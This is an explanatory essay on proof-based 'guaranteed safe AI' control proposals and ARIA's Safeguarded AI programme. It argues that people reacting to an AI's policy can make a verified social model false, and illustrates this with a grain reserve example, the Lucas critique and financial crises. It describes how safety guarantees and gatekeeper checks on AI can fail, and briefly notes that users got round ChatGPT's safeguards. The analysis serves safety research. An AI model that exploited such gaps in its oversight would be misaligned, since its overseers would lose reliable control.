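# Whether an AI that acts on a verified model of society makes the model false

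## What does a safety proof about a society say?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems by letting them act only with a quantitative proof that their actions are safe. The proof holds relative to a mathematical model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. For a chip or an aircraft controller, the model can draw on physics and engineering. Other uses, such as traffic, food supply or economic policy, need a model of people. People can find out what the AI is doing and change their behaviour, so the model may stop being true because the AI acted on it.

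The case for proof starts from the weakness of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. Tests find particular failures but cannot rule out the ones nobody thought to look for. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI in critical roles to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

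### The three components

A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* is a program that checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes. It produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

Suppose a government lets an AI manage a public grain reserve, while private traders also hold stocks. The world model covers harvests, imports, spoilage, prices and the amount that traders store. The part about the traders is a *social model*, which is the part of a world model that describes how people and institutions behave. The specification might require that the chance of running out of grain before the next harvest stay below one in a thousand. The AI proposes a rule for buying and selling, and the verifier computes an upper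 limit on the chance of a shortage under that rule. The government lets the rule run only if that limit is below one in a thousand.

The AI's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. For example, a household might have a policy of restocking its cupboard whenever it is down to three tins, and buying six tins today would be a single action under that policy.

Dalrymple and colleagues set three criteria for a guaranteed safe system. The specification must encode society's standards of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, which can be a strict proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows. The world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where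 feasible. This third criterion is very demanding when the environment includes people, because the AI's effects include their reactions to it.

### What "relative to a model" means

A safety proof shows that if the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the policy keeps the risk below the stated limit. Other evidence has to support the assumption that the world does behave in one of those ways. A system can therefore fail even if its proof has no errors. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which a proof about software alone does not cover.

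Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand per day, the guaranteed probability over a year is about 69 per cent. The formula also needs an ε that holds while the AI is acting, but an error rate estimated from the years before the AI arrived measures how well the model fitted a society without it.

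Under the paper's formal definition, a world model can leave out people's reactions because the policy is not one of its inputs. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. A world model m takes the current state of the world and the current action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates.

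Two grain policies could both buy 1,000 tonnes today but differ in a drought, when one would release the whole reserve and the other would hold most of it back. Because the current state and action are the same, m returns the same predictions for both. But traders who know the policies would respond to them differently. If they expect a large public release in a drought, they expect lower drought prices and have less reason to store grain themselves. A modeller can fix this by including traders' beliefs about the policy in the state of the world, or by building a separate model for each policy. The definition permits either fix, and the demand to model all relevant effects arguably requires one of them, but nothing in the mathematical form shows the modeller that a fix is needed.

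### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. In their list, a causal model records which things influence which others, and a probabilistic one attaches probabilities to those influences.

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world sit in the training data |
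| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models that humans have made |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | Nothing; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

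Engineers can sometimes write an adequate model by hand, as they have for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. The authors doubt that this will work for an AI that deals directly with human users or the world economy. There the model has to come from machine learning or some other automatic method, and many learning methods tend to produce wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. The authors favour inferring a whole distribution over possible theories from the data, so that the guarantee reflects the model's uncertainty. Exact inference usually takes too much computation to be practical, though they think approximations are becoming feasible.

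Level 3 seems to be the highest level a social model can realistically reach. Nobody can derive a grain trader's behaviour from the laws of physics, and few useful statements about food supply hold in every possible world. But experts auditing a social model mostly compare it with past behaviour, which includes no period when this AI ran the reserve.

### What the proposal concedes about people

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a world model will often have to include human behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They add that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead that the model contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check all of them. They also write that the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations,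 so designers should assume that conditions after deployment will differ from those in the data.

They give an example of people reacting to an AI, though they use it to criticize testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, one might conclude that it fails less than once per million miles. That conclusion could stop being true if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. A proof would fail in the same way if its world model assumed that drivers' behavior stays the same.

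The paper's sketches of applications show how easy it is to overlook reactions. The sketch for autonomous vehicles lists models of humans, their preferences and their objectives, but the one for an AI that designs geoengineering to stabilise the climate lists only a model of climate dynamics under various interventions. Yet a government that expects an AI to stabilise the climate may feel less pressure to cut its own emissions.

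Some critics object that the world is too complex to model. Proponents of safety proofs reply that an AI dangerous enough to escape control would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing for societies than for machines. A capable planner can adjust its plans every day as people react, whereas a safety guarantee needs a model written in advance that stays true for as long as the guarantee has to last. What the planner has learned about people may also be in a form that no auditor can read. Proponents also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

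Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model used to veto harmful outputs has to forecast the human social world as well as the physical one, because AI does unforeseen harm in both. Theories of nature have fairly precise limits within which they apply, explain a great deal of data from few assumptions, and usually predict. Newton's mechanics, for example, works at speeds far below that of light, and physicists know roughly where it stops working. In Worden's view, social theories lack all three strengths, and a good one would probably imply that human behaviour is unpredictable. Worden's partial answer is to use broad probability distributions, which would block more of the AI's proposed actions. Worden overgeneralizes here, since some regularities in economics are well measured. These complaints would apply even if people never heard of the AI. People's reactions to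 the AI are a further problem, and they can disrupt a regularity that was well measured beforehand.

### Where the programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is spending £59 million on these ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI. It began in mid-2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

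In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its selection of a team to develop specialised AI systems for the work and put the £18 million into mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had beaten expectations, so the needed abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had in mind a first demonstration of the tools, a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

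ARIA then also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software steers physical or operational processes, and moved its applications work towards cybersecurity. It had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI than an open chat interface, on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, that hypothesis has proved false. Nora Ammann took over as programme director and Dalrymple became an adviser. Some of the work still involves people and markets. A team led from the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 professionals to model pharmaceutical supply chains.

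In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme starts with cybersecurity and is to expand to energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices as the tools mature. The longer list of candidate domains includes inventory management, which would cover a grain reserve.

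Ammann also discusses macroeconomic modelling, but places it with climate and epidemiology under a separate heading, scientific modelling, where certified autonomy is expressly not the aim. The evidence in these fields is mixed and the causal structure uncertain, so the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". In ordinary usage, a correct model matches the economy, but a model can be consistent just by not contradicting itself or the evidence fed into it. Two consistent models can therefore forecast opposite effects from the same tax cut. A certificate of consistency would help economists find mistakes, but it would not justify putting an AI in charge of anything.

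The programme has since continued in this direction. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed open rolling funding for cybersecurity and a mix of active and closed projects on the underlying theory. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists £20 million for the cybersecurity call. Three to six teams will each receive roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which other teams will then attack.

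Proof is advancing fastest in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Attackers react to defences, but a theorem that covers every possible input to a program also covers whichever input an attacker picks after reading the theorem, so nobody has to forecast what the attacker will do. The proof about the grain reserve, however, depends on what traders will do, so a forecast is hard to avoid.

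Ammann thinks the approach suits fewer domains than the list might suggest. It suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids, supply chains and the management of research and development. It suits chatbots badly because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It also fits poorly where the outcome depends on individual people's actions in ways that do not average out across many people.

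### Reactions that do not average out

The law of large numbers helps a social model predict totals when people's deviations from the model are more or less independent. If one trader stores too much this month and another too little, the total stays close to the forecast. But a new public policy reaches all the traders at once, and the law gives no protection if they react in the same way. If each of them cuts stocks by a fifth because the government now holds a reserve, the total falls by a fifth, however many traders there are.

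*Reflexivity* means that people's beliefs about a social system, including published models and policies, change how the system behaves. When a traffic bulletin recommends an empty side road, drivers fill it. The Lucas critique, a version of this problem in economics, is the argument that relations estimated under one policy can change when the policy changes.

The *response function* R maps the AI's policy π to the behaviour R(π) that people settle into once they have adjusted to it. If a town doubles its parking charge and, some months later, a third fewer cars park in the centre, that is one point on the drivers' response function. Suppose the verifier checked π against a model built from the traders' old behaviour. The guarantee still holds if R(π) is among the behaviours that the model allows. If it is not, the proof's assumption is false, and the reserve may or may not be safe.

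How much R(π) differs from the old behaviour depends partly on the AI's size. A *price-taker* is an actor too small for its own behaviour to change the conditions it faces. An AI that trades a few tonnes of grain is close to being a price-taker, so other traders have little reason to study its rule. But an AI that runs the national reserve is large enough to affect prices, so a trader deciding how much to store has good reason to take its rule into account.

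## Why can acting on a social model make it wrong?

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s, when governments used large statistical models to choose between policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that these models forecast the next few quarters well. But he argued, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that they could not show what a new policy would do, because the policy would change the behaviour the models had measured.

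### Lucas's argument

Lucas wrote the standard model of the time as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, such as prices, output and stocks of goods. The outside influences x include government actions, and e is random shocks. The numbers in θ describe behaviour, such as the share of an extra pound of income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, fed different government actions x into F, and compared the results. This works only if θ stays the same whatever the government does.

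Lucas gave a reason to expect θ to change when the government changes its policy rule. The numbers in θ summarize people's decisions. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine has to predict future prices and taxes, and its prediction depends on how the government usually behaves. If the government adopts a new rule and firms know about it, they revise their predictions and decide differently, so θ changes. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the government's rule. A change in λ alters both the government's actions and how people respond to any given action, but the models of the time captured only the change in the government's actions.

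One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much such credits raise investment, using a method that treated every credit as permanent. Suppose a machine costs 100 and the credit is 10. As in Lucas's calculation, capital costs firms 14 per cent a year and machines wear out at 15 per cent a year.

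If the credit is permanent, a firm that buys now saves 10, which is worth 11.4 a year later. But next year other buyers can still get a new machine for 90, so the remaining 85 per cent of the firm's machine will be worth 76.5 instead of 85. The firm loses 8.5 in resale value, so its net gain from the credit is only 2.9.

Now suppose credits last one year and return after an average of five years without one. A firm that buys in the credit year keeps the whole 11.4, because no credit next year will push down the resale value. A firm that buys in an ordinary year faces a one-in-five chance of losing 8.5 when the credit returns, which is an expected loss of 1.7. The advantage of buying in the credit year is therefore 13.1, or about 4.5 times the 2.9 that a permanent credit is worth. In Lucas's model the extra investment is proportional to this incentive, so a forecast that treats the credit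 as permanent is too low by the same factor. The factor is about 7 if the credit almost always vanishes after a year and returns the year after. Lucas expected somewhat smaller factors in reality, where firms take time to adjust.

In every case, the government gives a credit of 10 this year. Firms respond differently because they expect different things next year. A world model that takes only the current action as input gives one prediction for all of these cases.

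The example also shows why a good forecasting record is weak evidence for a social model. Hall and Jorgenson's method could fit decades of data and still fail under a new rule. Lucas noticed that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors, which keeps short-term forecasts accurate even while θ drifts.

The idea is older than Lucas's paper. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces it to the econometrician Ragnar Frisch and describes a dispute about how much it explains. The classic case is the Phillips curve, a statistical relation in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Economists wrongly inferred that governments could exploit this relation as a stable trade-off (Ljungqvist, *Lucas Critique*, 2018). In the 1970s American inflation and unemployment rose together, with inflation reaching 12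 per cent in December 1974 and unemployment 9 per cent in January 1975. Economists whose approach Lucas had attacked, including Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder, looked for the shifts in behaviour that the critique implied and generally concluded that the rise had other main causes. Lucas showed that θ can change when policy changes, but the size of the change has to be measured in each case.

### Three ways an AI changes behaviour

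Some of the AI's influence comes directly from its actions. When it buys 1,000 tonnes of grain, the price rises and traders sell some of their stock. A fixed social model can include these effects, because the purchase is one of its inputs and past data show how traders respond to higher prices.

People also react to what they know of the AI's policy. *Crowding out of private stocks by public stocks* (Kim and Zulauf, 2019) models traders who know the price at which the government will release its grain. They start cutting their stocks as soon as they think a release is possible, even if none ever happens.

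People can learn a policy from the actions it produces, without reading it. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers a policymaker that repeatedly departs from its usual behaviour to stay on a chosen path. Forward-looking people would notice the pattern in these surprises and revise their beliefs about future policy. Responses estimated from past data would then no longer hold, except perhaps when the departures are too small for the public to notice soon.

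Finally, people may react just to knowing that such a capable actor exists. Airlines offer a parallel. In *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, Goolsbee and Syverson studied routes that the low-cost carrier Southwest suddenly became likely to enter. Established airlines cut their fares on those routes, and more than half of Southwest's total effect on fares came before it flew there. The airlines presumably knew that Southwest charged low fares, so they were partly reacting to the fares they expected it to charge.

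There are signs of such reactions to AI too. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US Treasury yields fell around the releases of 30 major AI models and stayed lower for weeks. In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of large banks to discuss Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public (Notice & Comment, *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*). They wanted to make sure that banks were taking precautions to defend their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). In both cases people changed what they were doing because of what an AI might be able to do, though neither case involved an AI running a public service.

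Evidence is mixed on whether people treat automated cars differently from human drivers. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, surveyed people in China and South Korea, who reported a greater intention to bully automated cars than human drivers. They may not act on that intention on the road. In a small British pilot study by the transport research company TRL, drivers typically did not feel they knew enough about automated cars to treat them differently, though some might adapt as the cars became common.

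A social model fitted to data from before the AI arrived leaves out how people react to the AI's existence and to what they know of its policy. The reaction to its existence is much the same whichever policy the AI follows, so modellers could measure it once the AI is in place and refit the model. Reactions to the policy are harder to add because they can change with each new policy.

### Why a price-taker escapes

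A very small actor avoids most of this. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a firm's performative power as the largest average change that any of its available actions can cause in the data of the people it deals with. They prove that the firm's gain from taking people's reactions into account, instead of just fitting its predictions to existing data, is at most proportional to this power. If the power is close to zero, existing data are almost as good a guide as a full model of reactions. They compare such a firm to a price-taker.

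An AI that trades only a few tonnes of grain is in the same position. But the theorem concerns average prediction error, and a safety specification may depend on a few people. If one large trader holds most of the private grain, the national stock can collapse while the average trader's behaviour stays the same. An actor's influence also depends on what others expect it to do, as well as on its present size. Southwest affected fares on the threatened routes even though it had no flights there. Traders could likewise react to a tiny pilot scheme if they expect the same AI to take over the national reserve next year.

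### The grain reserve in numbers

The following example is invented. In some years a country's harvest and imports fall short of what it needs. Each year, the shortfall has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 30 units of grain, a 4 per cent chance of exceeding 40, and a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 50. A shortage occurs when the shortfall exceeds the public and private stocks combined. The safety specification allows a 1 per cent yearly risk of shortage.

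Before the AI was introduced, traders held 20 units. The social model treats that figure as fixed, so the AI proposes a public reserve of 30 units, the smallest that brings the total to 50. The verifier correctly proves that the risk is 1 per cent.

The traders then learn about the reserve and store one unit less for every three units the government holds. Their response function is R(g) = 20 − g/3, where g is the size of the public reserve. With a reserve of 30, they store 10 units, so the total is 40 and the risk is 4 per cent.

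| Situation | Public reserve | Traders' stock | Total | Yearly risk of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0 | 20 | 20 | Over 10% |
| In the verified model | 30 | 20 | 50 | 1% |
| After traders adjust | 30 | 10 | 40 | 4% |

The proof is still valid. It shows that a reserve of 30 keeps the risk at 1 per cent if traders hold 20 units. Traders did hold 20 units when the modellers measured their holdings, but they no longer do, and checking the proof again would not reveal the change. The reserve has cut the risk from over 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but the government approved a risk of 1 per cent.

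Real traders cut their stocks when governments build reserves, but estimates of how much vary widely. Earlier studies of American government wheat stocks in the mid-twentieth century estimated that each public unit displaced 0.12 or 0.42 private units, or found no significant effect. Kim and Zulauf used data from 1952 to 1971 and let the effect change with the size of the reserve. They estimated that the first unit of public wheat displaced 0.97 units of private wheat, so it added almost nothing to the total. The first unit displaced 0.49 units for corn and 0.16 for soybeans. Each further unit displaced less, and by their equation the effect for wheat disappears when public stocks reach about nine-tenths of a year's use. The constant one-third in the example is therefore a simplification, but its size is plausible.

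Kim and Zulauf also found that private stocks fell further as the expected market price approached the government's release price. That tends to happen when grain is becoming scarce, which is when the country most needs private stocks.

### The hidden assumption in the error bound

The same problem affects the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, where n is the number of steps and ε is the chance per step that the model is wrong, because ε may depend on the policy that the verifier is checking. The bound is very sensitive to ε. Over 100 steps, it gives a guarantee of about 90 per cent if ε is 0.001, but only about 37 per cent if ε is 0.01.

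Writing the rate ε as ε(π) would be clearer because it can depend on the policy π. It might be 0.001 under the old policy and 0.01 under the one the AI proposes. A cautious modeller could use the highest ε that any permitted policy would produce, but that requires knowing how people would react to untried policies.

Experiments with simulated economies suggest that a change of policy can make a learned model badly wrong or barely affect it, depending on the change. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained neural networks on data generated under one policy rule and tested them under another. Where the new rule took the economy into unfamiliar states, training the same networks on data from other policy rules as well cut the error by a factor of 10 to 280. Where the new rule kept the economy within a narrower range than before, the error was already small. The simulations were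 standard macroeconomic models, which derive behaviour from people's goals and constraints. They assume that people's underlying preferences stay fixed when policy changes, which may not be true of real people.

Reactions can also make errors persist. Once the grain traders have cut their stocks, the model is wrong about them every year. Then ε is 1 and the bound falls to zero, but a shortage is not certain, because the bound is only a minimum. If the years are independent, a yearly risk of 4 per cent gives a 66 per cent chance of ten years without a shortage, compared with 90 per cent at the certified risk of 1 per cent.

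Using the model to search for a policy adds to the danger. The AI chose 30 units because that was the smallest reserve that met the specification, so even a slight cut in private stocks would have violated it. Any search for the cheapest policy that meets a safety limit tends to end at the limit, where a small error in the model can mean the policy breaches it.

### When a reaction breaks the guarantee

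A reaction breaks the guarantee only if the new behaviour falls outside what the model allows and the difference affects whether the specification is met.

A model can allow a range of behaviour. If the modellers had allowed for traders holding any amount from 10 units upwards, the model would have covered the traders' cut to 10. The verifier would also have rejected the reserve of 30, because the risk in the worst permitted case was 4 per cent. The government would have had to find another policy, but it would not have approved this one on a false premise.

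A model can also be badly wrong without reducing safety. With a public reserve of 60 units, the traders in the example would hold nothing. A model that put their stock at 20 would be completely wrong about them, but the total would still be 60 and the risk no higher than 1 per cent, because the government would have paid for a reserve large enough to make up for the error.

Some reactions make the outcome safer. The banks that took precautions because of Mythos presumably became harder to attack. In the grain example, bakers might distrust an AI with the nation's food and store 10 extra units of flour. If the traders cut their stocks by 10 at the same time, the total would return to 50 and the risk to 1 per cent. Whether such a reaction makes the model false depends on how the modellers wrote the assumption. Any increase in private stocks makes the model false if they assumed exactly 20 units,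 but the same proof still holds if they assumed at least 20.

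## Have financial models failed because people acted on them?

Finance is a good place to look for models that fail because people use them, since many traders may act on the same model and exchanges record the resulting prices. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) studied how economists' models changed the markets they described. *Performativity*, in its strong sense, means that using a model makes the world more like the model, while *counterperformativity* means that using it makes the world less like the model. The invented grain reserve example shows counterperformativity, because traders cut their stocks once the AI acted on its model of them.

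A researcher can look for either effect by comparing prices before and after traders adopted a model. A move towards the model's predictions is consistent with performativity, but other changes over the same years may have caused it. It also helps to find a mechanism, such as a trade that people made because of the model and that would push prices in the observed direction. MacKenzie, a sociologist, expects some doubt to remain even then.

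Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that it may be too easy to call a model performative. Markets consist of what people do, so any theory that traders use is trivially part of the market. Calling a model performative is interesting only if prices would have been different without it.

### Option pricing before and after 1987

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, up to a set date. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike price. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of what options should cost. They showed that an investor can copy an option's payoff by holding the right mix of shares and cash and adjusting it as the share price moves. The option should cost the same as the copy, because otherwise traders could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the other, and profit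 without risk.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $80 tomorrow. A call option with a strike price of $100 will then pay either $20 or nothing. An investor can get the same payoff by borrowing $40, adding $10 of their own and buying half a share for $50. The half share will be worth $60 or $40, which leaves $20 or nothing after repaying the loan (ignoring interest). The option should therefore cost $10 too.

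The full model repeats this step continuously. It assumes that share prices follow a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last and very large changes almost never happen. It also assumes that trading is free, that everyone can borrow and lend at the same rate, and that all investors, including those using the model, are price-takers, meaning they can buy and sell without moving the price.

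Prices did not fit the model at first. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford describe a trader who had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange in April 1973. On the first day, call options cost 30 to 40 per cent more than the model implied. The trader phoned Scholes to complain that the model was a joke. Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it, and the trader asked for more money in order to sell the overpriced options.

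Traders can more or less look up every number the model needs except the share's volatility, which is how much its price fluctuates. They could therefore run the model backwards, from an option's market price to the volatility that would justify it, which they called the *implied volatility*. If the model is right, options on the same share should have the same implied volatility whatever their strike price. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding pairs of options whose implied volatilities differed. The trader would buy the relatively cheap option and sell the relatively expensive one. This trade, known as spreading, tends to narrow the difference in implied volatility.

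The economist Mark Rubinstein later tested the model on Chicago prices from 1976 to 1978, mainly by checking whether implied volatilities matched. The fit was good by the standards of social science, and even better for options on share indices in the early 1980s. But spreading had been removing the discrepancies Rubinstein was looking for. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to exploit price differences, not because it discovered existing price patterns.

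Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The exchange opened at almost the same time as the model appeared and replaced brokers' one-off contracts with standard ones that professionals competed to trade. Competition alone could have brought prices down. The evidence is stronger for implied volatilities, because spreading is a specific reason for them to match.

Traders' use of a bad formula could not have made it true in this way for long. MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled the formula's price for a call option. Buyers who trusted the formula would have kept losing money and soon stopped using it.

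The good fit ended with the stock market crash of October 1987. Since then, options that pay out after a large fall in the market have had higher implied volatilities than other options, which traders call the volatility skew. In effect, buyers pay extra for protection against a crash. The skew was still there three decades later, when MacKenzie and Bamford were writing.

The skew does not prove that using the model made it false. Crashes may always have been more likely than a random walk implies, and traders may have ignored the danger until they lived through one. The break counts as counterperformative only if trading based on the model helped cause the crash.

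### A rule that sells as prices fall

The main candidate is a trading strategy called portfolio insurance. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realized that investors who wanted protection against losses could copy a put option, instead of buying one, by selling shares as the price fell and buying them back as it rose. A typical rule required a fund to sell more than 20 per cent of its shares after a 10 per cent fall in the market, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash for the US government. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures instead of shares. These contracts follow the value of a whole share index and were quicker and cheaper to trade.

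The rule works well for one small fund. If many funds use it, their sales push the price down, so they have to sell again.

A rough calculation shows how these sales can deepen a fall in share prices. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms put the value of insured shares at $60 billion to $90 billion. If a 10 per cent fall requires funds to sell a fifth of their insured shares, a 1 per cent fall requires them to sell about $1.2 billion, using the lower estimate. If sales of that size lower the price by another 0.5 per cent (an invented figure), funds must sell again, which lowers it by a further 0.25 per cent, and so on. The total fall is then twice what the original bad news would have caused.

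| Insured shares | Sales after a 1% fall | Further fall from those sales | Total fall if bad news alone would cause 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $0.3 billion | 0.125% | 5.7% |
| $60 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.5% | 10% |
| $90 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.75% | 20% |

The amount of insured shares more than quadrupled during 1987. In this calculation, insurance adds less than one percentage point to the fall with the amount insured at the start of the year, and at least five with the amount insured by October. An investor who had tested the strategy on earlier prices would have seen little sign of trouble.

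### October 1987

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after news of a large US trade deficit and of a bill to end tax benefits for company takeovers. Over the following days, the Dow Jones index fell from just over 2,500 points to 1,738. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms later traced the insurers' sales of futures during those days.

| Day | Futures sold by portfolio insurers | Change in the Dow |
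|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | $0.5 billion | −95 points |
| Thursday 15 October | $1.0 billion | −57 points |
| Friday 16 October | $2.1 billion | −108 points |
| Monday 19 October | $4.0 billion | −508 points |

By Friday evening the market had fallen about 10 per cent. The insurers' rules required them to sell at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders understood the rules well enough to see that more sales were coming. Some of them sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. These traders were reacting to the insurers' policy as well as to the sales the insurers had already made.

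On Monday the Dow fell 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day fall ever. Besides the $4 billion of futures, three insurers sold nearly $2 billion of shares in New York, but they still sold only a small fraction of what their rules required. The main index futures fell 29 per cent. Rubinstein and fellow economist Jens Jackwerth later calculated that the probability of a fall that large was 10⁻¹⁶⁰ if prices followed the model's random walk.

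MacKenzie and Bamford recount that the futures trader at Leland's own firm warned that day that making all the sales the strategy called for would send prices to zero. The firm could no longer assume that its own trades would not affect prices.

Rubinstein (1988) writes in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* that the crash undermined two preconditions of portfolio insurance, cheap trading and prices that move without jumps. Most insured funds stayed above their promised minimum return, though many did worse than expected. As in the grain example with a public reserve of 60 units, the guarantee could hold even though the assumptions failed. Cautious programmes, which had already hedged about half of their holdings, probably did better than aggressive ones.

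### How much of the crash did insurance cause?

The trading records show how much the insurers sold, but not how far their sales moved prices. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms attributed a prominent part in the crash to them. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes a similar "cascade theory" as perhaps the most widely held view. According to this theory, insurers' sales drove down futures prices, and other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which pushed down share prices too.

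In *This Is the End*, Bookstaber (2017), who had helped to popularize portfolio insurance, also blames it for the crash. The strategy became so successful that the market ran short of buyers when its users needed to sell. The investment manager Bruce Jacobs went further, arguing that the strategy caused the crash and had also fuelled the boom before it (Burr, *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance*). There is some support for the second claim, since pension funds that adopted portfolio insurance typically put more money into shares because they expected to be able to get out quickly.

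There are good reasons to doubt that insurance explains most of the fall. Insurers accounted for only about a seventh of Monday's trading in shares and futures. Among large institutions, mutual funds sold more shares in New York than the insurers did. The insurers' sales of nearly $6 billion were also only about 0.2 per cent of a stock market worth roughly $3 trillion. In standard theory, sales that small should barely affect prices, because other investors will buy once shares become slightly cheaper.

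Leland and Rubinstein argued in *Comments on the Market Crash* that if a few large traders did cause the crash, economists must reject the standard model of markets. Both had a business interest in portfolio insurance, so they were not neutral. But their argument also applies to their own product, which relied on the market being able to absorb its sales.

Foreign markets also fell. London was down 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened, which suggests that investors had reasons to sell unrelated to the insurers' orders that day. But a hurricane had closed the London market on Friday, so some of Monday's drop was probably London catching up with New York.

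MacKenzie concludes that it seems impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance worsened the crash. It is easier to show that the strategy's assumption failed, because whatever started the fall, the insurers needed to sell more than the market could take near the current price.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The bond trader John Meriwether founded the investment fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1993, with Scholes and Merton among its partners. The fund looked for pairs of closely related assets whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper asset, borrowed and sold the more expensive one, and waited for the prices to converge. The profit on each pair was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to trade on a large scale. At the start of 1998 it held about $25 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a 4 per cent loss on the assets would have wiped out the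 capital.

On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its rouble debt. LTCM had little money in Russia, but nervous investors around the world sold assets that were hard to trade and bought safer ones. LTCM had generally bet the other way, and it lost about 44 per cent of its capital in August. The Federal Reserve feared the effects of a sudden sale of all the fund's holdings, so in late September it arranged for a group of banks to put in $3.6 billion.

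MacKenzie treats imitation as central to the crisis. LTCM's success had led other firms to make similar trades, and some changed their own models of mortgage-backed securities to match what they guessed Meriwether's group was using. This created what MacKenzie calls a "superportfolio", a large set of overlapping positions spread across many firms. Firms that lost money in Russia had to sell other assets in the superportfolio, which lowered prices and forced the remaining holders to sell too.

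MacKenzie's *Fear in the Markets*, in the London Review of Books, explains how banks' risk controls made the crisis worse. Many banks used models to estimate how much each trader's positions could lose, and set a limit on that amount. When prices became more volatile, traders reached their limits and had to sell, even at terrible prices. Because so many firms were selling the same things, markets that had been only loosely related began to move together. LTCM had relied on spreading its money across these markets to reduce its risk.

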